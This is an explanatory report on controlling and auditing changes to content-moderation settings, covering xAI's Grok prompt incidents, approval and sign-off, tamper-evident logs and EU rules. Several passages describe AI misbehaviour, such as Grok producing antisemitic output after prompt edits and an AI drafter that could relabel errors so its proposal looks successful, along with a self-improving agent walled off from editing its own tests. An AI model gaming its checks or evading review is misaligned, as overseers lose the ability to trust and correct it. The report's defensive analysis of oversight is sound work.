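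xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat noted that the company didn't explain who had made the edit or how it had got past the review.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had updated the public prompt itself over the July 4 weekend, with a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the new prompt also included an instruction to assume that subjective views from the media were biased.

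xAI blamed a separate change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the chatbot went live, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. xAI's post-mortem, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, traced the behaviour to three instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI found these lines through ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see what changes. It ran them after the harm. A test on hostile posts before release might have exposed the same problem.

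Publishing the prompts did not reveal these instructions in advance. Willison found that xAI updated its public copy by hand and that the line about political correctness had never appeared in it, so anyone reviewing that copy was not seeing the same prompt that Grok received.

Monitoring did not stop the problem quickly either. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* reported that the update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at around 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI said it noticed the bad answers that morning, so at least three hours passed before it removed the cause. Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in a single hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The monitoring team might have shortened the incident, but 24-hour staffing is of limited use if nobody on the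 night shift can trigger a rollback.

The promise of extra checks is harder to judge. xAI said the May edit broke its rules, but the company itself made the weekend edit in July, so a check that stops employees from acting alone would not have prevented it.

The prompt may not have been the whole cause. Willison relayed programmer Ian Bicking's argument that a prompt tweak could not push other models so far, and Musk also blamed the underlying model. On a smaller scale, The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after the February edit was gone, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. This is another reason to approve a prompt and a model together.

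xAI's publication practices improved somewhat. On July 15 it published its next fixes line by line, and by November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed public prompts for several versions of Grok.

Approval does not protect against a change that the company wants. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. They allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If they are right, the mode was a deliberate product decision, and an internal reviewer would probably have approved it.

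### Review rules and technical blocks

A company can control prompt changes with a review rule, which tells employees to get approval first, or with a technical block, which keeps an unapproved prompt from running. In February, an xAI employee could put a prompt edit live alone. By May the company had a review process, but somebody could still get around it.

A system might block unapproved changes by requiring a signature for each configuration file. The reviewer approves one exact file, and an approval service signs the file's hash with a key that neither the proposer nor the reviewer can use directly. Before the moderation system loads a configuration, a separate program calculates the file's hash and checks for a valid signature linked to two different people. If it finds none, the system keeps running the last approved version. If someone changes even a comma after approval, the hash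 no longer matches and the file won't load. This protects against edits made between review and activation as well as edits that skip review.

Blocks have gaps too. An administrator who can rewrite the loading program can switch off the check, and someone can misuse the emergency access that most systems need. The July incident suggests a less obvious gap, because if xAI's block covered only the published prompt files, it would have missed instructions added by upstream code. A block should therefore check all the text that reaches the model, except the user's own content, after every program has added its part.

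A company can easily test whether its system blocks unapproved changes by having an employee try to push a harmless edit without approval. If the edit goes live, the system isn't enforcing the company's review rule.

### When approval is real

A block on unapproved changes can ensure that a second person clicked "approve", but not that they read the proposal. In a 2026 engineering post on its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company was worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

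A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 proposals a year and five are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 95, one who rejects five at random also approves 95, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100. Their approval rates are almost the same, but only the perfect reviewer reliably blocks the bad proposals.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and compared them with research on how well people perform this task. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing it. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using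 the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

Much of the research behind Green's argument concerns people who judge one algorithmic decision at a time, often quickly. Someone who reviews a threshold change can take an afternoon and look at thousands of outcomes together, which makes sign-off a more realistic task. His demand for evidence still applies, because a platform that cites sign-off as a safeguard should know how often its reviewers catch a bad change.

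Requiring two people to approve a decision, often called the four-eyes principle, doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Schickora tested the principle with a standard bribery game in which participants could accept money for a decision that harmed others. Corrupt decisions were more common when two people decided together than when one decided alone. The pairs' messages suggested that the desire for profit tended to prevail in their discussions.

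The experiment is only indirect evidence, because moderation reviewers rarely take bribes and they judge someone else's proposal rather than make a joint decision with a partner. But it suggests that a second person helps less when both people gain from the same answer. If the analyst and the head of policy both earn a bonus for reducing complaints about false removals, both have a reason to favor the threshold of 0.90. A reviewer from the team that works with harassment victims would have less reason to approve it without scrutiny.

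Adding reviewers can even let more bad proposals through. Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of bad proposals. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss only 16%. If the second trusts the first, the pair still misses 40%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and so misses 70%, the pair misses 49%. The platform can keep their judgments independent by having both reviewers record a verdict before either sees the other's, as in Xiaohongshu's double-blind checks.

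The team can also make real review more likely by grouping edits into fewer, larger proposals. A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend 15 minutes on each of 40 proposals or two hours on each of five. But a harmful edit can go unnoticed in a group of useful ones, and rolling back the group removes them all. The team can reduce that risk by testing each edit separately before asking for approval of the group.

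A platform can also check each prediction a month later. If the analyst predicted 1,500 extra violations a day and the fresh sample suggests 3,000, the reviewer should know, and should trust the analyst's next estimate less. Over a year, these comparisons show which proposers are reliable and which reviewers accept weak evidence. They can't show whether a reviewer rejects too many good changes, because rejected changes never go live.

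Staff can directly measure how often a reviewer catches bad proposals by planting some. They write a plausible request with a serious flaw, such as a change that loosens a rule but is described as tightening it, and send it through the normal queue. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of flaw that staff thought to plant. The system has to block planted proposals from going live even after approval, or the test could cause an incident.

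### When an AI system drafts the change

AI tools can also write the proposal. At Uber, the program that drafts list edits is not allowed to relabel the errors it works from. If it could, it might relabel a wrongly blocked message as correctly blocked, and its proposal would appear to have fixed the error.

Someone other than the proposer must sign off on a change, but an AI draft makes it less clear who the proposer is. If an engineer asks a model for a new prompt and then approves it, only one person has judged the edit. The platform should count the engineer as the proposer and have someone else review the edit. Otherwise anyone could approve their own changes by having a model write the first draft.

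A second model can help with checking. When Uber needs labels for live messages, a stronger model judges each one without seeing the filter's decision. People then settle the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The sample matters because two models can make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from similar data. For the same reason, approval by a second model can't replace sign-off by a person.

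AI drafting also makes approval fatigue more likely. An analyst might write two proposals a week, while a program could write 50 overnight, each with a fluent justification. The platform can cap how many reach the reviewer and use the automated tests to discard the rest. Automatically approving changes that make the rules stricter would shorten the queue further, but it has its own risks. The reviewer should judge a sample of the posts whose outcomes would change before reading the program's explanation, because a program can easily write a polished case for a bad edit.

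## The audit trail: what is recorded, how it is protected and what the law requires

Suppose a user complains in June that the platform left up a threat in March. To answer, staff need three logs to find out which threshold applied to that comment, who approved the threshold and on what evidence.

The change log has an entry for each configuration change, and the decision log has one for each piece of content the system judged. The access log lists everyone who viewed or edited the settings or the other logs, or tried to. On the invented platform with a million comments a day, the change log might grow by a few entries a week and the decision log by a million a day.

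The access log can expose changes that bypassed the approval process. An engineer who edits a live prompt directly won't file a change record, but the access log still records the login and the edit. An access log might have shown who made xAI's unauthorized prompt edit of May 2025. People who can change settings should not be able to edit this log.

### A change record, filled in

| Field | Entry for the change from 0.80 to 0.90 (invented details) |
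|---|---|
| Setting | Harassment removal threshold. The system removes comments that score at or above it |
| Old and new values | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Type of change | Loosening |
| Reason | Appeals show that the system removes too many harmless comments |
| Prediction | 3,500 fewer removals a day, of which 2,000 are harmless comments and 1,500 are violations |
| Evidence | Results from stored cases and shadow mode, with a hash of each file |
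| Proposer | The analyst's name, March 2, 10:15 |
| Approver | The head of policy's name, March 9, 16:40 |
| Versions | 57 before and 58 after, with a hash of each |
| Activation | 5% of comments from March 10, all comments from March 17 |
| Rollback | Version 57 |
| Previous record | Hash of the entry before this one |

The evidence field needs hashes because a link to a live dashboard would show different numbers in June than the head of policy read in March. The results of the change belong in a new record that refers to the original. If staff could add results by editing the original, they could also change the prediction to match what happened.

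### Why each decision needs a version

A decision record needs the content's ID, the time, the scores, the action and the configuration version. Staff can't always work out the version from the date and the change log, because two versions run at once during a staged rollout. From March 10 to March 16, version 58 applies to 50,000 comments a day and version 57 to the other 950,000. Their thresholds differ, so a comment that scores 0.84 on March 12 is removed under version 57 but stays up under version 58. Even after full activation, some servers may load the new version later than others.

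One decision can also involve several verdicts. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for public officials to be hanged, and a news outlet posted the video on Facebook. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times. Two human reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Policy experts decided that it didn't, and the Oversight Board upheld their decision. A log entry that read only "left up" would omit the flags and the disagreement, which are the best clues that the classifier or the rule handles political speech badly.

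Recording the configuration version lets staff replay a decision by running it again under the configuration that produced it. To replay a threshold check, they need only the stored score, which they can compare with the threshold, such as 0.84 against 0.80. To rerun the model, they need everything the platform pinned in that version of the baseline. They also need the software that prepared the text, the settings that control randomness, any surrounding messages the model read and the comment's original text, since its author may have edited it later.

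The log should include the LLM's original output, because replaying the decision may be impossible if the provider has retired the model. Where replay is possible, staff can run the decision 20 times, because an LLM's verdicts vary by chance. If the original verdict comes back 19 times, it was typical of that configuration, but if it comes back only twice, it was unusual. Replay tests only whether the settings explain the decision. It can't reveal a badly chosen threshold, which gives the same bad decision every time.

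### How a hash chain exposes edits

The people who run a log can usually edit it, and they may want to after a harmful configuration change. An edit to a digital file can leave no trace. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) contrasts this with a laboratory notebook, whose pages are numbered and sewn in, so that removing or replacing one leaves marks.

A hash chain can help protect an audit trail. A hash works as a file's fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Each new record in the chain contains the hash of the record before it. The software then hashes the whole new record, including that copied value, and stores the result in the next record.

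Suppose the change log has four records, and record 2 describes the threshold change. Someone edits the prediction in that record from 1,500 extra violations a day to 3,000 to make the forecast look accurate. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original hash | After the edit to record 2 | After the editor recalculates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41f | a41f | a41f |
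| 2 | 7c09 | 3be2 | 3be2 |
| 3 | e2b8 | e2b8 | 90cd |
| 4 | 51d6 | 51d6 | b82e |

After the edit, record 2 has the hash 3be2, but record 3 still contains the old value, 7c09. Anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. The editor can correct record 3, but that changes its hash, so record 4 needs correcting too. Once the editor has done both, all four records agree again, and a person who has only the log can't detect the edit. The one remaining difference is that the latest hash is now b82e instead of 51d6.

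Someone outside the platform must therefore already hold the value 51d6. Haber and Stornetta found that the only attack left against their scheme was to forge a chain long enough to exhaust whoever checks it. The company Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To change a published hash, a forger would have to alter every printed copy. A moderation platform could send its latest hash to an auditor or regulator each evening. It could still rewrite records made since it last sent a hash, so a platform that changes settings often should send hashes more often.

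A single outsider might help with a forgery. Haber and Stornetta proposed a second scheme in which the document's hash selects several users at random, who must all sign. If half the users would cheat and the scheme requires 50 signatures, a forger would have to try about a quadrillion versions of the document to find one whose hash selects only cheats. A platform would have far fewer witnesses to draw on, but this method would stop it from picking witnesses who favor it.

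Checking a record in a long chain is slow because the auditor needs everything between that record and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. With four records, the software combines the hashes of records 1 and 2, combines those of records 3 and 4, and then combines the two results into a single top hash. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator supplies record 2, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor recalculates the top hash from these and compares it with the top hash they already hold. In a log of 80 million events, such a proof is about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain.

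This makes it practical to protect both the decision log and the much smaller change log. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the invented platform makes about 12 decisions a second.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. This suits moderation because the platform keeps its own log and has reasons to hide mistakes. For example, it could show one version of the log to a regulator and another to an auditor. To catch this, the people who hold top hashes have to compare them and demand proof that the newer log contains everything in the older one. The log gives no protection unless they make these checks and at least one of them is honest.

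Even a well-checked log can contain false entries. The chain preserves whatever reason the analyst gives for a change, even a misleading one. The record looks the same whether the head of policy read every page of the results or approved the change without opening them. But if an outsider received the hash before activation, the platform can use the chain to prove that the analyst made the forecast before seeing the results.

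The log may also be missing entries. A chain of four records looks complete even if someone made a fifth change and never logged it. Staff can look for gaps by comparing logs. If the decision log contains a version hash that has no entry in the change log, somebody changed the configuration without recording it. If the platform received a million comments and logged 990,000 decisions, 10,000 decisions are missing.

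A better approach is to require that a change be logged before it goes live. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that it uses the kind of tree Crosby and Wallach describe. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from these logs. Similarly, the program that checks a configuration's signature before loading it could also require proof that the change record is in the log.

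### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes the most detailed duties (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022). Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, and the EU's AI Act add further duties.

| Law | What it requires | What it means for the change from 0.80 to 0.90 |
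|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15 | Regular public reports on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | The change affects the totals, but the platform need not mention it |
| DSA, Article 17 | A statement of reasons to each user whose content the platform restricts, including any use of automation | Users learn why a comment came down, but not which threshold applied |
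| DSA, Article 34 | Very large platforms assess their risks every year, and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on them | A new assessment only if the change counts as such a function |
| DSA, Article 37 | A yearly independent audit of very large platforms | An auditor may examine the change after it is live |
| Online Safety Act | A new risk assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation, and a written record of each assessment | A new assessment only if the change is significant |
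| AI Act | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, and a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Nothing, because moderation is not on the high-risk list |

None of these laws requires a named person to approve a threshold change before it goes live. The FedRAMP rules for US government cloud services are stricter, requiring a decision on each proposed change.

Article 34 is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a check in advance. It requires a risk assessment before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on a platform's risks, but the Act defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact". A platform that replaces its classifier with an LLM probably has to do a new assessment, while one that moves a threshold can argue that it has only adjusted an existing function. A platform can also assess a change, find that it carries risks and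 still go ahead, so the assessment isn't an approval.

The DSA does require people to take part at other points. Vargas Penagos describes human involvement under the DSA as part of a set of procedural safeguards. Article 41 requires the management of a very large platform to approve its strategies for handling risk at least once a year. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, but complaint review covers one decision at a time, not the threshold behind it. Platforms must also tell users about significant changes to their terms, but moving the harassment threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 doesn't change the written rule.

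In the UK, a change that leaves up 1,500 more violations a day could well count as significant, because some harassment is a crime. But the platform makes that judgement first, and the regulator, Ofcom, can only challenge it later. A cautious platform could record in each change entry why it did or didn't treat the change as significant. This would take a minute and give Ofcom something specific to examine.

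The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not content moderation, so its rules on logging and modifications don't cover moderation systems, though they would suit them well. The same kind of classifier would be high-risk if an employer used it to filter job applications. High-risk systems must log events automatically. A change to one is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Providers can therefore describe changes in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical devices.

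The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744. The changes postpone key duties for high-risk systems, according to Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026). They mostly concern deadlines and supervision and keep the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

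The DSA may change. The European Commission opened a call for evidence on December 4, 2026, as part of its evaluation of the law. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists topics including the reporting of content, complaints and out-of-court disputes, but not control over changes to moderation settings. Courts have not yet settled whether users can sue a very large platform for breaking the DSA, according to EU Law Analysis (2026), so enforcement depends largely on the Commission.

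### What the EU's public database reveals

The DSA has created an enormous public decision log, because platforms must send each statement of reasons to the Commission's DSA Transparency Database. Each entry follows a form with 35 fields (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*), which cover matters such as the category of violation and the use of automation. The fields don't include the configuration version, and the entries leave out the content itself for privacy reasons, so nobody can replay a decision from the database.

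Over 99.8% of entries cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. The Commission also keeps a database of current and earlier versions of those terms, from which Ranucci and colleagues retrieved 480 documents by 31 services in July 2026. Outsiders can therefore see when a platform rewrote its harassment rule, but not when it changed the threshold for enforcing it.

The form's categories also overlap. Nudity and age restrictions appear under a catch-all category for other violations of a platform's terms, although more specific categories cover much of the same material. Two platforms can correctly file the same removed post under different categories. A sudden shift between categories may therefore mean only that a platform has changed how it fills in the form.

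The database also covers only restrictions. On the invented platform, the move from 0.80 to 0.90 would cut entries from 10,000 a day to 6,500, and the 1,500 extra violations left up each day would not be recorded. A researcher would notice the drop in entries, but it could equally mean that users had behaved better or that the platform was late in filing.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. YouTube usually recorded about 113,000 actions a day, but for October 5, 2023, it recorded 732,000. Nearly all of that day's entries concerned disabled ads, and YouTube had marked them as decided without automation, which the researchers found implausible. They couldn't determine the cause of the spike from the database. A version field would have shown them whether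 it began with a new configuration.

Platforms also publish their own reports, which researchers can compare with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the second half of 2025, after the Commission had introduced standard templates. It covers 630 million database entries from the same eight platforms. The figures below count actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, and the two columns should be nearly equal.

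| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the totals in the platforms' own reports nearly match those in the database. YouTube's report has about 176 times as many actions on user content as the database does, yet its two figures for ads differ by less than 2%. X files entries only for illegal content, so the database is missing more than 20 million actions that X took under its own rules. X also filed nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and its entries arrived a median of 31 days after the decision.

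Platforms also give conflicting accounts of automation. In 2023, TikTok reported that it removed 45% of the non-ad content it took down automatically, but the figure in its database entries was 95%, for periods that only partly overlapped. X reported that 74% of its actions on accounts were automated, but it marked every database entry as involving no automation. In late 2025, X still marked nearly all its entries that way, even though it dated almost all the decisions to the day the content appeared.

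The two studies can't establish which figure is right or why the figures differ. Trujillo and colleagues list possible causes, including mistakes, different ways of counting and different readings of the law. The studies also can't detect an action that a platform left out of both records. Still, comparing two records exposed problems that neither would have revealed alone, so platforms have good reason to compare their own logs regularly.

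The error rates that platforms must now publish are even harder to use. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for ads. Under the usual definition of recall, the first figure means that its automated tools caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content, which is hard to believe. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 but a recall of 0.52.

Facebook's two figures can both be true, because most posts break no rule and leaving them alone counts as a correct decision. On the invented platform, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 affects 3,500 comments a day and cuts recall from 70% to 55%, but accuracy only changes from 99.40% to 99.45%. Six-month averages also hide short changes. If the platform ran at 0.90 for ten days and then rolled back, its recall for the half-year would be 69.2% instead of 70%. Regulators could learn much more if platforms reported error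 rates separately for each major configuration version.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report against the template before publication, and suggest registering a hash of each file. A hash would reveal whether a platform had replaced a report after filing it, but would not correct mistakes in the original. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also proposes checking the public records against platforms' internal data, which would depend on a complete decision log. The Commission discussed the database and the reports with platforms at a workshop on December 2, 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

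Risk assessments and audits are also public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's publication built an AI search tool to help readers find passages. A change log would be easier to read because each entry concerns one decision.

### What to publish and what to keep

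Publishing the change log would let outsiders find changes that the platform missed or preferred not to discuss, as users did when they noticed xAI's prompt edit in February 2025. It would also help people who want to evade the rules, though how much depends on the setting.

An evader who sees a blocklist can misspell every word on it. A threshold of 0.90 helps only evaders who can see the scores. If the platform relies on a scoring service that anyone can query, a harasser could reword an insult until it scores 0.89 and then post it. Announcing that the harassment rule is looser could also encourage some people to test it. The added risk from disclosing these details is hard to estimate, because evaders already learn a lot by posting and watching what stays up.

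A platform could reduce the risk by publishing only part of each record at first. For the threshold change, it could give the date, the policy area, the direction, the predicted effect and the approver's job title. It could release the remaining details after a year, when the setting has probably changed again. The approver's name should stay in the internal record, since people who decide what others may post can become targets of harassment. Regulators and auditors could see the full record.

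The platform can publish the hash of the complete record on the first day so that it can later prove it hasn't altered the withheld details. The software has to add a long random value to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only secret is a two-digit threshold, an outsider could hash all 100 possible versions of the record and see which one matches.

The decision log raises a different problem, privacy, because replay requires the platform to store what people wrote, which can include private messages and posts they have since deleted. A breach would expose some of the worst things people have said or received, and employees could read them out of curiosity.

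The platform can store the score and version for every comment, which take little space and are enough to find the comments that a threshold change affected. It can limit stored text to the comments it removed and a random sample of those it left up. The sample is necessary because any violations the platform missed are among the comments it left up. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain about a decision, so six months is a sensible minimum for keeping removed comments. On the invented platform, at a threshold of 0.80, that comes to about 1.8 million removed comments, compared with 183 million comments in total.

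If each decision record contains only a hash of the comment combined with a random value, staff can delete the text and the random value without breaking the log's chain. Crosby and Wallach also designed a way to delete old records from a log and prove that the operator removed only those the agreed rules allowed. A platform could use it to show that it had deleted everything older than six months and nothing newer. While the text exists, the access log should record each time someone opens it and why, so that a manager can find an employee who reads stored messages without a reason.

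## Loosening and tightening: telling them apart and the case for treating them differently

The analyst who proposes a change to the harassment threshold also enters the type of change in the change record. If a loosening needs more evidence than a tightening, the analyst has a reason to write "tightening", and even an honest analyst can get the direction wrong. The platform therefore needs software that classifies changes without relying on the proposer.

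### Comparing what two versions act against

The software can tell a loosening from a tightening by comparing the content that each version of the configuration acts against. A tightening only adds to that content, and a loosening only removes from it.

For some settings, the software can tell whether a change loosens or tightens moderation by comparing the old and new values. Whatever the comments contain, raising the removal threshold can only let more of them through and adding a word to a blocklist can only increase removals, so neither change needs a test. The software does need a table of which direction tightens each setting. That table belongs in the frozen baseline, because anyone who could edit it could mislabel every later change.

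Written policies have no values to compare, so when someone edits a prompt, the software has to run the old and new versions on stored comments and count the decisions that differ.

| Comments that only the old version removes | Comments that only the new version removes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some | Tightening |
| Some | None | Loosening |
| Some | Some | Mixed change |
| None | None | No difference found |

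A test like this can refute a label but can't prove one. If an analyst calls a prompt edit a tightening and the new version leaves up a comment that the old one removed, the analyst is probably wrong. If the test finds no such comment, there may still be some outside the sample. An LLM's verdicts also vary by chance, so the team should first run the old version twice on the same comments. If the two runs differ on 20 comments in 10,000, a new version that differs from the old one on 22 may have changed nothing.

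Vendors' labels are a poor substitute for the comparison. Microsoft's Azure filter rates harmful content as low, medium or high in severity, and customers choose the level at which blocking starts. Starting at low blocks the most content. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* calls this the strictest configuration, but a table in Microsoft's overview of the same controls calls it the least restrictive. An approver who relied on that table would mistake tightening for loosening.

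### Changes that tighten and loosen at once

A single proposal might lower the harassment threshold and raise the nudity threshold. Some posts that used to stay up would now come down, and others that used to come down would now stay up, so neither version is stricter than the other. The analyst can resolve this by filing a separate proposal for each threshold.

A new model is harder to split, because it scores every comment afresh. The invented platform might replace its classifier and keep the threshold at 0.80, with these results:

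| Comments per day (invented figures) | Violations | Harmless comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models remove | 6,700 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| Only the old model removes | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Only the new model removes | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |

The new model leaves up 1,000 comments a day that the old one removed, 300 of them violations. Total removals still rise from 10,000 to 10,300 a day, so the change looks like a slight tightening from the totals alone. It is a good change, since false removals fall from 3,000 to 2,600 and missed violations fall from 3,000 to 2,300. Most real improvements are mixed changes, because a better system leaves up harmless comments that the old one removed and catches violations that the old one missed.

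In principle, a platform can divide any mixed change into a tightening followed by a loosening. It first removes every comment that either model would remove, 11,300 a day. It then switches to the new model alone, which releases 1,000 of them. This works because versions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members can be combined into one at least as strict as both and another no stricter than either. Running two models costs more, and the intermediate version makes more false removals than either model alone, so the platform would normally take both steps at once. The division still helps in review, because the reviewer can read separate samples of the 1,000 released comments and the 1,300 newly removed ones and judge each group by the standard for its direction.

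The safest default is to treat a mixed change as a loosening, because otherwise a proposer could hide a loosening inside a larger tightening. This default sends most improvements to the slower queue, which is tolerable for a model that changes a few times a year. For lists and thresholds that change every week, it gives analysts a good reason to propose loosenings and tightenings separately.

The software's comparison can miss the effects of a new exemption. An exemption from a removal rule, such as one for posts about breast cancer symptoms, should be a loosening. But if it affects 20 posts in a million, a test on 10,000 random posts will most likely contain none of them, and the software will report no difference. An LLM given the text "health education is allowed" might also become stricter about nudity in art, because the policy now names one exception and omits others. The analyst should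 supply test posts that the exemption covers and similar posts that it doesn't, and the software should never approve a change to written rules just because it found no difference.

Moving content from automatic removal to human review is a loosening, because reviewers will release some of it. How far it loosens enforcement depends on whether the content stays visible while it waits. If the platform sends reviewers the 3,500 comments a day that score between 0.80 and 0.90, but they can handle only 2,000, the backlog grows by 1,500 comments a day, all of them visible if waiting comments stay up. If the platform took those reviewers from the hate speech queue, it has also loosened enforcement there without changing any setting in that queue. The change record should state what happens to waiting comments and where the reviewers came from.

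### Rules that already treat the two differently

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, an open-source program that runs AI agents and can propose changes to its own policy. The component that writes proposals can express only edits to policy rules, such as a new threshold or another blocked category, so it cannot propose changes to the tests its proposals must pass. Separate code classifies each proposal by its position in a policy lattice, whatever the proposer claims. Each proposal includes a prediction of its effect on stored cases, and the program closes the proposal if the measured effect doesn't match. A tightening that passes the tests can take effect without human approval, but a loosening always requires it.

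In Soni's demonstration, the program scores each action an agent wants to take for novelty and risk, and answers with one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. The program lowered its notify threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so an action that scores 0.65 used to fall below the threshold and now falls above it. The program still responds to everything it responded to before, and now also responds to actions that score between 0.59 and 0.80. The change is therefore a tightening, just as lowering a removal threshold is.

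This is one author's demonstration of a single adopted change, and Soni acknowledges grading the results with tests from the same project. An exhaustive check of the program's main safety property covers only a simplified model of how the program grants permission to act, not the scores. In a separate test on three sets of held-out cases, tuned thresholds cut missed detections from 50–67% to zero and caused no false alarms. That can happen only if the scores separate bad cases from harmless ones perfectly, which moderation scores rarely do. On the invented platform, a lower threshold also removes more harmless comments, so a person would have to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

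Microsoft lets customers loosen Azure's content filter to a set minimum without approval. By default, the filter blocks content of medium and high severity. Any customer can loosen it to block only high severity, and any customer can turn off the detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Customers need approval only to switch the main harm filters partly or fully off, or to have them label content without blocking it. Microsoft's access terms for the service make the same distinction. A customer's developer can also override the usual filter configuration for a single request by naming a different one.

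Extra requirements for loosening a filter can amount to a refusal if the proposer has no way to meet them. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) described a startup whose work involves sensitive material. It had already set the filter to block only high-severity content, but the filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk. The startup applied for modified filters. Microsoft rejected the application as "Unmanaged", meaning the startup wasn't a managed customer, and said it wasn't accepting applications for that status. This is one customer's report, but Microsoft's own documentation also restricted these applications to managed customers and said that nobody could currently become one. The stated reason concerned the startup's customer status, not the evidence for the change. A platform that sets extra requirements for loosening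 should give the proposer a way to meet them.

Microsoft divides the decision differently in Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant. According to Microsoft, administrators decide whether users can switch off harmful-content protection, and users who have the option then decide when to use it within a conversation, for example to summarize offensive material.

### Why loosening might deserve more scrutiny

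A bad change in either direction does harm. The argument for stricter controls on loosening than on tightening is that missed violations do more harm than false removals and are harder to reverse, and that people push harder for loosening.

Whether missed violations do more harm than false removals depends on the content. In the running example, raising the threshold to 0.90 is right if a missed violation does less than 1.33 times as much harm as a false removal. If it does half as much, as it might for mild insults, the change reduces harm by the equivalent of 1,250 false removals a day. If it does three times as much, as it might for threats, the change increases harm by the equivalent of 2,500 false removals a day.

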